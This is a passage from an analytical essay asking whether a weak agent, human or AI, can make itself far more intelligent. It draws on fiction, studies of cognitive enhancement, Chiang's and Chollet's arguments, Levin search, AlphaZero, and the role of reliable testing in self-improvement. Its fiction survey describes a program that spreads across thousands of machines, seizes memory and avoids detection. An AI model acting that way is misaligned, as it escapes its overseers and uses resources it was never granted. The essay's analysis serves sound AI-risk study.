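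The new geniuses build a starship within months, but in Black Gate's account nobody tries to raise intelligence further. Every device they build or use to change minds lowers intelligence. One group tries to restore the inhibiting field, and a scientist's wife, unable to bear the change, uses laboratory equipment to shock herself back to her old level.

Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (a 1959 story, expanded into a novel in 1966) comes closer to the case of a weak agent. Charlie Gordon has an IQ of 68. Surgeons give him an operation they have already performed on a mouse called Algernon, and over a few months his IQ rises to 185. He surpasses the people who treated him. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes a scene where Charlie asks Professor Nemur, who leads the project, about a new paper on enzymes in an Indian journal. Nemur hasn't read it, because nobody has translated it,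 and Charlie concludes that his doctors are frauds.

Then Algernon begins to decline. Charlie studies the operation himself and finds that the larger the artificial gain, the faster it disappears. He is right, and within months he is back where he started. Charlie is a weak agent who comes to understand the changes to his own mind better than the people who designed them, yet he can't repair the fault. Diagnosing a fault and fixing it take different abilities, and fixing it may also need tools that don't exist.

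Even at his peak, Charlie isn't superintelligent. His IQ reaches 185, and on the bell curve that defines IQ, about one person in 140 million scores that high or higher. That would be around sixty people alive today.

In Thomas M. Disch's *Camp Concentration* (1968), the army injects prisoners with a drug that enormously increases their capacity to learn but soon destroys their bodies. According to Reactor, one prisoner survives by swapping minds with a general, using a device built in the prison laboratory. The prisoners use their increased intelligence to escape the drug's physical effects, but not to make themselves more intelligent.

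In the film *Limitless* (2011), Eddie Morra, a struggling writer, takes a pill that works within a minute and wears off in a day or so. He finishes his book in four days, learns languages and makes a fortune on the stock market. He depends on a supply of the drug until late in the film, when he says he has paid laboratories to improve it and no longer needs to take it. This is a small loop of self-improvement, in which what he gained from the drug let him get a better version of it.

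### When gains lead to further gains

Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, while still at school. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister thought the plot sounded dull except for the part about a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee.

Norman Simmons is a chimpanzee whose thinking is split between his brain and a powerful computer. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and would rather read science fiction than study. The scientists had connected his computer to the government's central files to program it, and accidentally left it connected. In six weeks Norman copies about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, everything the United States has on record. The information overwhelms him at first, but with practice he gets better at recalling only what he needs,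 and his intelligence rises with his command of the files. The mathematician in charge estimates that Norman, who is still learning algebra, could be well into calculus after two hours of study, because he can pick the clearest explanation from any textbook.

This is a limited loop, because Norman improves his method of using information, much like the learning that Good called "type II", but never changes the computer's design. He also starts out more capable than he appears, since the chimpanzee is the less capable half of a system whose other half is a computer that human experts built. The 10<sup>15</sup> bits of information in the story equal 125 terabytes, and anyone with a phone can now look up a good deal of the world's public knowledge. This access has made people better informed, but it hasn't given many of them abilities like Norman's, so his must come mostly from his close link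 to the computer.

In Vinge's story, Norman can't think coherently more than about fifteen miles from his computer because the signal takes too long, and he collapses while fleeing. Fifteen miles is far too strict a limit, since a radio signal covers that distance in about 80 millionths of a second, whereas nerve signals take thousandths of a second to cross a brain. But a distributed mind would face some limit of this kind, and few other stories include one.

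At the end, the general who has been hunting Norman learns that the Soviet Union has wired a dog in the same way. He realises that the invention means an "increased capability for invention", since an enhanced person could design the next enhancement. He expects each side to build one because the other will. Vinge never wrote the sequel about a human. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

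Chiang's own story "Understand" (1991) goes further into self-improvement than any of the others. Leon Greco has severe brain damage after falling through ice. His doctors treat him with hormone K, which regenerates neurons, and he becomes more intelligent than he was before the accident. According to David's Book World, the increase is proportional to the damage, and nobody else on the hormone was as badly hurt as Leon.

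Leon's doctors give him the first doses, but he outwits the CIA and obtains a fourth himself. He then starts to change how he thinks. He says that conventional languages hold him back, so he is designing a new one, beginning with the basic components of logic (quoted in Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*). Eventually he can watch his own mind at work and see the equations that describe it. He also learns physical skills in two or three repetitions instead of thousands, according to *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, a set of informal essays on the story.

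Leon therefore goes through several stages that other stories run together. An outside treatment makes him cleverer, and he uses his new intelligence to get more of it. When that stops helping, he redesigns his methods of thought. He then concludes that a human brain can't support the mind he wants, and plans to develop technology that can. This is nearly the path that Yudkowsky later described for a seed AI, though Chiang has since argued against the idea that computers will improve themselves in this way. Before Leon can develop the technology, a second patient, Reynolds, kills him with a mental command that Leon's own mind carries out. According to SuperSummary, Reynolds wants to use his intelligence to help humanity, while Leon regards intelligence as an end in itself.

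### Modest machines

Some stories about computers that start out weak also rely on outside help, while others rely on self-improvement. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep adding memory and processors to the computer that runs a lunar colony. By the third year it has one and a half times as many components as a human brain has neurons, and the added hardware has made it a conscious person, much as if it had reached Good's critical size.

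Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) begins with a much weaker agent. A student writes a program to break into mainframe computers. The program has two goals, to acquire more memory and to avoid detection, and it can alter its own code. The student believes he has deleted it, but three years later it has spread to thousands of machines and contacts him in English.

P-1 is the purest case in these stories of a weak agent improving itself, but also the least well explained. Ryan makes it plausible that a program could spread, since real viruses and worms have done so, but spreading to more machines doesn't make a program able to reason. Ryan explains that ability by giving P-1 time, reading and a great deal of memory.

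### What the stories have in common

| Story | What raises the intelligence | Does the gain lead to more? | What limits it | How long the rise takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hampdenshire Wonder* | The parents' wish | No | An early death | Complete at birth |
| *Brain Wave* | The Earth leaves an inhibiting field | No | The brain's natural level | Days to weeks |
| *Flowers for Algernon* | Surgery | No | The gain fades | Months |
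| *Camp Concentration* | A drug | It lets one prisoner save himself | The drug kills | Months |
| *Limitless* | A drug | It pays for a better drug | Supply and side effects | Under a minute |
| "Bookworm, Run!" | A link to a computer | Yes, through practice | Distance from the computer | Six weeks |
| "Understand" | A hormone | Yes, through redesign | The human brain | Weeks or months |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Engineers add hardware | No | The hardware | About three years |
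| *The Adolescence of P-1* | The program spreads and alters itself | Yes | The number of computers | About three years |

In almost all of these stories, someone or something else makes the agent smarter, and in most of them the gain does not lead to further gains in intelligence. Only Leon and P-1 change their own workings in a way that makes the next change easier. The two machines also improve more slowly than any of the people, the opposite of what most writers on AI would now expect.

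Writers have a practical reason to start with a character of low intelligence. SF Encyclopedia's *Intelligence*, a reference entry that surveys more than a century of fiction about intelligence, describes the difficulty of writing about a mind that neither the reader nor the writer can fully comprehend. Starting with an animal or a person of low intelligence lets the reader follow the early part of the change. The entry gives *Brain Wave* and *Flowers for Algernon* as the best-known examples, but the method is older. In Bertram Atkey's "Slave of the Pit" (1921), a blow on the head turns a dull labourer into something like a genius, and a second blow turns him back.

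The endings also partly serve the plot. Chiang observes that killing the character spares the author from having to show what a superintelligence would do, and he finds the same device in story after story. Weak beginnings and downfalls give authors more to write about, so we shouldn't read much into how often fictional geniuses have them.

### Training one ability

If one capacity lies behind most mental abilities, and practice can raise that capacity, then people who train hard on one task should also improve at others. Psychologists can test this by training people and measuring how their other abilities change. Spearman's correlations can't test it this way because they compare different people.

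One of Leon's first signs of genius is that he can remember fourteen digits after hearing them once. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980), an ordinary undergraduate went from seven digits, which is about average, to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice over some twenty months. He was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became a near-record time for the mile. When the test switched to letters, his span dropped back to about six. He had learned an excellent method for remembering digits, but his general memory had not improved.

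In 2008, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues raised hopes for a more general effect with *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory*. Their volunteers practised a task called dual n-back, in which they watched a square move around a screen while listening to a series of letters. They had to say when the square's position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, they had improved more than untrained people on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns, and those who trained for longer gained more.

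But the comparison group in that experiment had done nothing, so the trained group's higher scores could have come from motivation or expecting to improve. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) tested this in *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training*. They randomly assigned people to twenty sessions of dual n-back, twenty sessions of an unrelated visual search task, or no training. All three groups took 17 ability tests. The people who practised n-back got much better at n-back but did no better than the other groups on the tests.

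Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, mostly support Redick's findings. Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) did find a gain from n-back training across 20 studies, equivalent to three or four IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on all kinds of working-memory training. People improved on other memory tasks, but there was no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group also had a task to do. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled the meta-analyses themselves. Once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the average effect on abilities unlike those trained was zero.

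A few weeks of computer exercises may be too little to raise general intelligence, so these results don't prove that nothing could. But they do make it hard to believe that people have an easy way to raise it.

### Schooling

School lasts much longer than any training experiment, and it is better at raising intelligence. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. Cleverer children tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing educated people with uneducated ones would overstate the effect of schooling. The pooled studies dealt with that problem in three ways.

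| Design | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Adjust for an intelligence test taken before the extra schooling | 1.2 IQ points |
| Compare people before and after a law made everyone stay longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The average across all the studies was 3.4 points a year. The cut-off design gives the largest figure partly because it tests children while they are still at school and the lessons are fresh. The changes in the law probably come closest to an experiment, because the pupils didn't choose to stay. Some of the effects were still detectable in old age.

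This is good evidence that intelligence test scores can rise for reasons other than inheritance, but weaker evidence for a dial. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a larger set of tests at about 70. The scores best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly and had no effect on the general factor. This is one study of one generation, but its result matches those of the training experiments.

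The most important question for self-improvement is whether one gain makes the next one larger. We can't tell from an average gain per year of schooling whether the tenth year adds more than the ninth. Experiments with young children suggest that gains shrink when the help stops, a fairly common and milder version of Charlie Gordon's decline. Protzko (2015), in *The Environment in Raising Early Intelligence*, analysed 39 randomised trials with 7,584 children and found that the gains faded after the programmes ended because the children who had received help lost their advantage, rather than because the other children caught up.

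### Gains across generations

The largest documented rise in human test scores happened across whole populations. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 2.8 IQ points a decade, a trend often called the Flynn effect. By the standards of 2013, an average person from 1909 would score around 70, close to Charlie Gordon's score before his operation.

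Edwardians' low scores by modern standards can't mean that they were so much less intelligent than people today, and Flynn didn't think they did. His *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) showed that the gains in IQ scores were uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions that ask how two things are alike, such as dogs and rabbits, but only about four on vocabulary and two on arithmetic and general knowledge. Flynn argued that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests happen to reward. Someone from 1909 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true but would earn few marks.

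Genes change too slowly to explain such a rapid rise, and in some countries it has since reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) used the test scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991 and found both the rise and the later fall between brothers in the same family. That rules out most explanations based on which families have more children, and it means something in the environment raised the scores and then lowered them.

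Dickens and Flynn (2001) proposed a self-improvement loop in people. A child who is slightly better at reading enjoys it more, reads more, gets into a better class and improves further. The effect is stronger when everyone around the child is improving too. In their model, this lets small changes in the environment produce large changes in scores. But the total gain can still be limited. If each point gained leads to surroundings that add another half a point, an initial gain of one point becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds two. The generational gains are consistent with a loop in which each round adds less than the one before.

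Real gains are also much slower than those in the stories. Charlie gains 117 IQ points in a few months. At the average rate that scores rose in the twentieth century, the same gain would take more than four hundred years.

### Drugs

The drugs people actually take to think better are mostly stimulants. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of single doses in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for sleep disorders, improved it by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ test, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, although these studies mostly measured narrower abilities.

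Doing better on a simple attention task may not help with a hard problem. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Smart?*, gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more moves, but they chose more haphazardly and packed less value. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

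In this small experiment, the clever people's performance fell the most, whereas in *Limitless* Eddie Morra's dealer tells him that the drug "works better if you're already smart". Stimulants seem to make people try harder, which helps only those who were not already using their effort well.

The closest real parallel to *Brain Wave* is iodine. The body needs it to make thyroid hormones, and children whose mothers lack it in pregnancy can suffer lasting brain damage. Bleichrodt and Born (1994) pooled 18 studies and found that people in iodine-deficient areas scored 13.5 IQ points lower on average than similar people elsewhere. That difference is larger than the effect of any drug on healthy adults, and iodised salt costs almost nothing. But iodine raises intelligence by removing a restraint on brain development. Giving more to a child who already has enough doesn't help, and too much can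 harm the thyroid.

### Why evolution hasn't already done it

Evolution gives a general reason to expect small effects from simple treatments. If a minor change to brain chemistry made people much more intelligent without any drawback, a mutation would probably have produced it, and natural selection would have spread it. Since we don't all have it, the change either doesn't work or has a drawback. Yudkowsky has called a version of this argument "Algernon's law", after Charlie's mouse. Disch's drug is consistent with the law, because it kills the people it makes brilliant.

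Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn the argument into a question to ask of any proposed enhancement: if it would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They don't think evolution rules out enhancement. A good answer shows where an enhancement might work, and they describe three kinds.

The conditions that limited the human brain may have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. For most of our history, a person whose brain used more would have starved in a bad year, but where food is plentiful, that person could eat enough. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section.

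People may also want traits that natural selection doesn't favour. Selection spreads genes that leave more descendants, and the ability to prove theorems has never reliably helped people have more children. A change that improved abstract reasoning but slightly reduced fertility would have died out, though many people might still choose it.

Finally, evolution may not have been able to produce such a brain. Natural selection works through small steps that each have to be useful, or at least harmless, so it can't scrap a design and start again. The human eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells, and no series of small improvements seems able to reverse that arrangement. Evolution is also slow, and a few thousand years of farming and cities may not have been long enough for it to adapt us to them.

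The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that the largest opportunity lies in combining genetic variants that already exist. Thousands of variants each appear to raise or lower intelligence slightly, and nobody has the better version of all of them. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), he estimated that a person who did might be a hundred standard deviations above average. He assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them, and his figure is hard to interpret because IQ ranks people within a population. But his basic point is sound, because the argument from evolution rules out only simple improvements without drawbacks, and changing thousands of genes together isn't simple.

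Editing those genes wouldn't be self-improvement either, because someone would have to do it in an embryo, and the result would be a cleverer adult about twenty years later.

The measured effects fit the argument fairly well. Stimulants slightly improve healthy people's mental performance and may impair it in other ways. Schooling helps more, but it takes years of work by teachers. The large, cheap gain comes from correcting a nutrient deficiency, which restores the brain to the condition it evolved to be in.

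### Minds that can be edited

This evidence applies to one of the weak agents from the start of the report, the ordinary person who wants to become far more intelligent. The measured methods add a few IQ points, or perhaps ten or twenty over a childhood with a great deal of help. None comes close to producing superintelligence, and apart from the modest feedback loop that Dickens and Flynn propose, there is little sign that one gain makes the next one bigger.

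This evidence from people applies much less to software. Every treatment that researchers tested on people worked through the senses or the bloodstream and left the brain's basic method of learning unchanged. The student who memorised 79 digits couldn't inspect the mechanism he was using and apply it to letters, but a program with access to its own code could at least try. It could also make a thousand copies of itself, change each one differently, test them all overnight and keep the best, whereas a trial of schooling takes years and the pupils can't start again. Changing how a mind is built can also have effects that no amount of training has, as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human suggests.

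The argument from evolution is also weaker for AI, because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to work on brains and engineers have had only decades to work on AI. AI systems are therefore much more likely than brains to have room for simple improvements that nobody has noticed.

But a version of Bostrom and Sandberg's question also applies to a weak AI. If a change to its code would help, why haven't its engineers already made it? They are better at designing AI than it is, and they have been looking for improvements. They might not have had time to try everything, or they might have rejected the change because it cost too much or because they had a different goal. A weak AI that tested enough changes could find some that they had missed, but it would be searching where more capable people had already searched.

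## Can an agent build something more capable than itself?

A weak AI might find improvements that its engineers had missed, but some writers doubt that any agent can design a mind more capable than its own. If they are right, the loop of self-improvement can never start. Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem in research on self-improvement is whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one. The problem is limited to intentional invention because more capable things have certainly come from less capable ones without anyone intending it.

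### Chiang's argument

Ted Chiang's 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" is the best-known case against self-improving machines. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argued that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350, and that a person with an IQ of 350 could then solve the next problem of the same kind. Chiang saw no reason to believe that intelligence works this way. Each increase might be harder to achieve than the last, and progress could stop at a level where nobody is intelligent enough to make anyone more intelligent.

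Many people have an IQ of 130 or 160, but none of them knows how to raise an adult's IQ from 70 to 100. Iodine achieves nearly half of that gain, but only in children who would otherwise lack it. If high intelligence made it possible to work out how to raise intelligence, we would expect very clever people to have solved the easy versions of the problem by now.

Chiang then considers the reply that nobody needs to understand a mind fully to improve it, because it may have a few "knobs" that someone only has to find and turn. His counterexample is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing them by hand, but they still can't explain how this wiring produces the worm's behaviour. The human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

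The worm is still a fair example. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) says that the exact relationship between its wiring, neural activity and behaviour "remains unresolved". Some computer models now reproduce basic behaviours such as crawling. But when one team stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them, the signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside their connections.

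This is good evidence that understanding a brain is hard, but part of the difficulty is getting the data. Zanichelli and colleagues say current models severely lack data, since a wiring diagram leaves out many of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. An AI with access to its own files could read all its settings exactly and replay any calculation it had made. It might still not understand what it read, but it would start with the kind of measurements that worm researchers have spent forty years trying to get.

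### Too simple to understand itself

An old saying expresses Chiang's doubt as something like a law of nature: if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to Emerson M. Pugh, whose son published it in a 1977 book and dated it to about 1938.

The saying would be true if brains always became harder to understand at least as fast as they became better at understanding things, but nobody has shown that they do. Many people can also share the work of understanding something. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but thousands of engineers who each understand a part can design a better one. *Until Its Time Comes*, a science fiction writer's reply to Chiang, argues that humanity as a whole might likewise come to understand the brain even if no individual could.

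That reply is more convincing for a civilisation than for a weak agent working alone. Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisations, where people invent tools that help other people invent better tools. An AI could perhaps imitate a civilisation by making many copies of itself. But a thousand copies of a mediocre engineer all have the same blind spots, unlike a thousand different engineers.

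### Small steps

Chiang's ladder looks hard to climb partly because its steps are 50 IQ points apart. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, another reply, suggests starting with a teacher whose IQ is 300 and a student who reaches 301. If that seems possible, the process only has to happen fifty times to cover one of Chiang's steps.

Yampolskiy summarises a more formal version of this argument by Chalmers. If one AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and if each increase in intelligence proportionately increases the ability to design the next AI, then repeating the process enough times leads to superintelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Chiang mainly disputes the second premise.

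If each improvement is smaller than the last, the total can have a limit, as in the loop that Dickens and Flynn proposed. If the first improvement added one point and each later one added 90% as much as the one before, the total would never exceed ten points. An agent that started at 300 points could easily reach 301 but could never reach 350. Its ability to make one small improvement is therefore little evidence of how far it can improve.

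Small steps are also harder to recognise as improvements, which this reply leaves out. Distinguishing an AI that solves 50% of its tasks from one that solves 60% takes roughly 400 test tasks for each, and distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 100 times as many. An agent that improves itself in tiny steps can easily find a worthwhile change and fail to recognise it.

### Improvement without understanding

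The other reply to Chiang has stronger support, because people have improved many things without understanding them. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* points out that engineers similarly decide how a neural network learns and give it data and computing power, but don't understand the network that results. It calls computing power the main "intelligence knob" we have.

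So AI does have the knobs that Chiang doubted existed. A weak agent may not be able to turn them, however, because it doesn't own a data centre and would have to persuade somebody to pay for one. It also matters that the human engineers who turned such knobs could see whether their networks were getting better.

Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, had taken Chiang's side four years earlier. He argued in a 2017 essay that billions of people, accumulating knowledge and tools over thousands of years, may eventually create a superhuman AI, but that no individual could, and that the AI would be no more able than an individual human to create something greater than itself. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded, Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that humans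 can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. No chimpanzee has ever built a rocket, but that doesn't limit what a differently built brain can do.

Yudkowsky's other examples come from games. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, and won. A single agent can therefore outdo many people working together, at least at chess. But Kasparov was the strongest player in the world, so his win illustrates what a strong agent can do against many weaker ones, whereas the question here is about an agent that starts out weak.

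None of Deep Blue's engineers could have beaten Kasparov, but they built a machine that did. An agent can evidently build something better than itself at a particular task. But Deep Blue could only play chess, not design chess computers, so the loop stopped after one step. For the loop to continue, the abilities that improve must include the ability to design the next version. Princeton CITP therefore puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion to explain why machine design would feed back on itself in this way.

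### Designers with no intelligence

Evolution is the most convincing example of a weak designer producing something more capable than itself. It has no intelligence, but it produced brains that can do calculus. Mutation and sexual reproduction alter genes whether or not the changes help, and animals that survive and breed pass their genes on.

Evolution produced human intelligence slowly. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, which is about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. If around 10,000 of our ancestors were breeding at any one time, evolution took about 2.4 billion individuals to get from an ape-like animal to us, and that animal was already very intelligent.

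A computer could run such trials much faster, but each generation would still have to finish before the next could begin. At an hour per generation, 240,000 generations would take 27 years. An hour-long test would also reveal much less about an agent than a lifetime of finding food, avoiding predators and getting along with other apes.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical forum post, uses evolution to argue the opposite. It concedes that intelligence can think ahead and jump across gaps that evolution has to cross in small steps, but argues that both abilities depend on luck when it comes to real novelty, which a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require. If so, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage than its proponents expect, but a weak agent would also have less of a disadvantage, because it can be as lucky as any other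 agent if it makes enough attempts. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to a rapid rise than to a weak starting point.

### Trying every program

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a method in the 1970s that needs even less insight than evolution. Levin search runs every possible program at the same time. A program that is *l* bits long gets a fraction 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of the available time, so each extra bit halves its share. The search tests each answer a program produces and stops when one is correct. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with two programs. If you don't know which is faster, running both side by side takes at most twice as long as running the faster one. Levin search extends this approach to all programs.

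If some program of length *l* solves the problem and has its answer tested in time *t*, the search will solve it in a time of roughly

2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*

The agent running the search doesn't have to know anything about the problem. The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program, apart from a constant factor. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *The New AI* that this constant may be huge.

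If *t* is one second, Levin search would find a 20-bit program in about 12 days and a 30-bit program in 34 years. A 100-bit program, which is about as long as 12 letters of text, would take almost three trillion times the age of the universe. In the same time, a computer a billion times faster could find programs only 30 bits longer. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that could become superintelligent, but it is surely more than 100 bits.

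Levin search therefore proves that a very stupid agent can find a very clever program, but the method is useless in practice. It also has a less obvious limitation. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that the search assumes a fast way of checking each candidate. Checking the factors of a large number is easy, because anyone can multiply them together, but checking whether a program is more intelligent than the one doing the search is much harder.

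### From random play to superhuman play

In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. Michie picked a bead at random to choose each move. He removed beads after the machine lost and added some after it won, and the machine got better at the game without understanding it.

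AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is similar to the matchboxes but far more powerful. It started with random play, given only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese game similar to chess), according to the paper that introduced it, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

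AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, and its training program then adjusts the network so that its suggested moves better match the search's and its estimates better match the final results. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

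This is a real loop, and the agent starts out as weak as a chess player can be. The sceptical forum poster had asked why nobody had seen a program teach itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter pointed out that a program had since done so.

AlphaZero needed about 20 million practice games to surpass humans at chess and about 44 million to beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing ten games a day would need about 5,500 years to play 20 million. AlphaZero played them in about four hours, partly because DeepMind could afford to run it on 5,000 specialised chips. A single chip would have taken more than two years.

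AlphaZero also didn't come close to redesigning itself. DeepMind's engineers wrote its learning method, which didn't change over 44 million games, so AlphaZero got better at chess but not at making chess programs. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that although the same method works for chess, shogi and Go, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, which took three days to surpass everything that people had learned about Go over many centuries. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with reasoning or scientific investigation. One possible reason is that the rules of Go determine the winner of every game correctly and with almost no computation, and there is no equivalent test for whether a system reasons well.

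### Why testing decides the outcome

An agent can easily make random changes to a program, but it has to verify which ones are improvements in order to keep them. Even a small error rate in that verification can make the program get worse over successive changes instead of better.

Suppose a weak agent thinks of 1,000 changes to itself. Because it isn't a very good engineer, only ten of them would help. Each of those ten would raise its ability by 1%, and each of the other 990 would lower it by 1%. The agent tests every change and keeps the ones that pass, which include 95% of the helpful changes. Whether it becomes more capable depends on how many of the harmful changes also pass.

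| Bad changes that pass the test | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Final ability (starting at 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 67 |
| 0.95% | 9.5 | 9.4 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 9.5 | 5 | 104.6 |
| None | 9.5 | 0 | 109.9 |

With a test that is right 95% of the time about good and bad changes alike, the agent loses a third of its ability. There are 99 times as many bad changes as good ones, so most of the changes that pass are bad. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results are false alarms. The agent breaks even if it accepts just under 1% of the bad changes, and gains about 4.6% if it accepts 0.5% of them.

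The rule behind the table is simple. If *g* is the share of proposals that are good, *a* the share of good ones that pass and *b* the share of bad ones that pass, the agent improves roughly when

*g* × *a* > (1 − *g*) × *b*

A weak agent has a low *g*, so it needs a lower *b* than a strong one. If one in twenty of its proposals were good, it could nearly break even with the 5% test. If only one in a thousand were good, its test would have to let through fewer than one in a thousand bad changes. So the agents worst at thinking of improvements need the best tests, but are also the least likely to be able to design them.

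Better proposals make up for a poor test only slowly. If the agent in the table doubled its share of good proposals to 2% but kept the 5% test, it would still lose about a quarter of its ability.

Repeating the test can help a lot. If the agent tests every change twice and keeps only those that pass both times, and the two results are independent, 0.25% of bad changes get through. The agent then gains almost 7% in ability instead of losing a third. But repetition helps only if the errors come from chance, like an unlucky choice of test questions. If the test measures the wrong thing, a bad change that passes once will pass every time.

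Psychologists made a similar mistake with rats. From the 1920s Robert Tryon selectively bred rats that made few errors in a maze, and within several generations he had a strain that was much better at it. When Lloyd Searle gave the rats a wider range of tests in the 1940s, the "maze-bright" strain was not generally cleverer, because Tryon had selected for what his maze measured.

Real improvements wouldn't all be worth exactly 1%, and an agent could keep a backup of its old self. But a backup only helps if the agent notices that it has got worse, which also requires a good test.

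### Where a weak agent could find a test

The best tests come from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A chess program's new version can play its old one a thousand times. A programmer can time two versions of a program to see which is faster, and a proof checker, a fairly simple piece of software, can confirm a proof that only a brilliant mathematician could have found. In each case the agent doesn't need to be clever to recognise a result it could never have predicted.

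A program that predicts text can also test itself by hiding the next word of a document, predicting it and checking its guess. A book of ordinary length supplies tens of thousands of these tests. But they measure prediction, and a program can get very good at predicting what people write about science without being able to do science.

An agent can also use physical tests to judge a design it doesn't understand, provided that the results arrive soon and the agent survives them. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. He uses the example to show how far a superior intelligence could exceed our understanding, but if somebody built the air conditioner and switched it on, the person from 1517 would notice the room getting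 cooler.

Many of the abilities that matter most for self-improvement have no such test. Choosing a research question may take years to pay off, and even then it's hard to tell a good choice from a lucky one. The same is true of long-term planning and of judging whom to trust. An agent could ask people to grade its work, but people would then be doing an important part of the improving. If it graded its own work, its limited abilities would also make it a poor judge. In experiments, language models have often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

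Even a perfect test doesn't make improvements easy to find. A commenter on the sceptical forum post observes that laying out a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Anyone can measure a route quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest one quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though they have not proved it. The commenter suggests that self-improvement might therefore hit diminishing returns early.

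The difficulty is less serious than it looks, because an agent only needs a shorter route than the one it has now, and simple methods often find routes within a few percent of the shortest.

### Proof as a test

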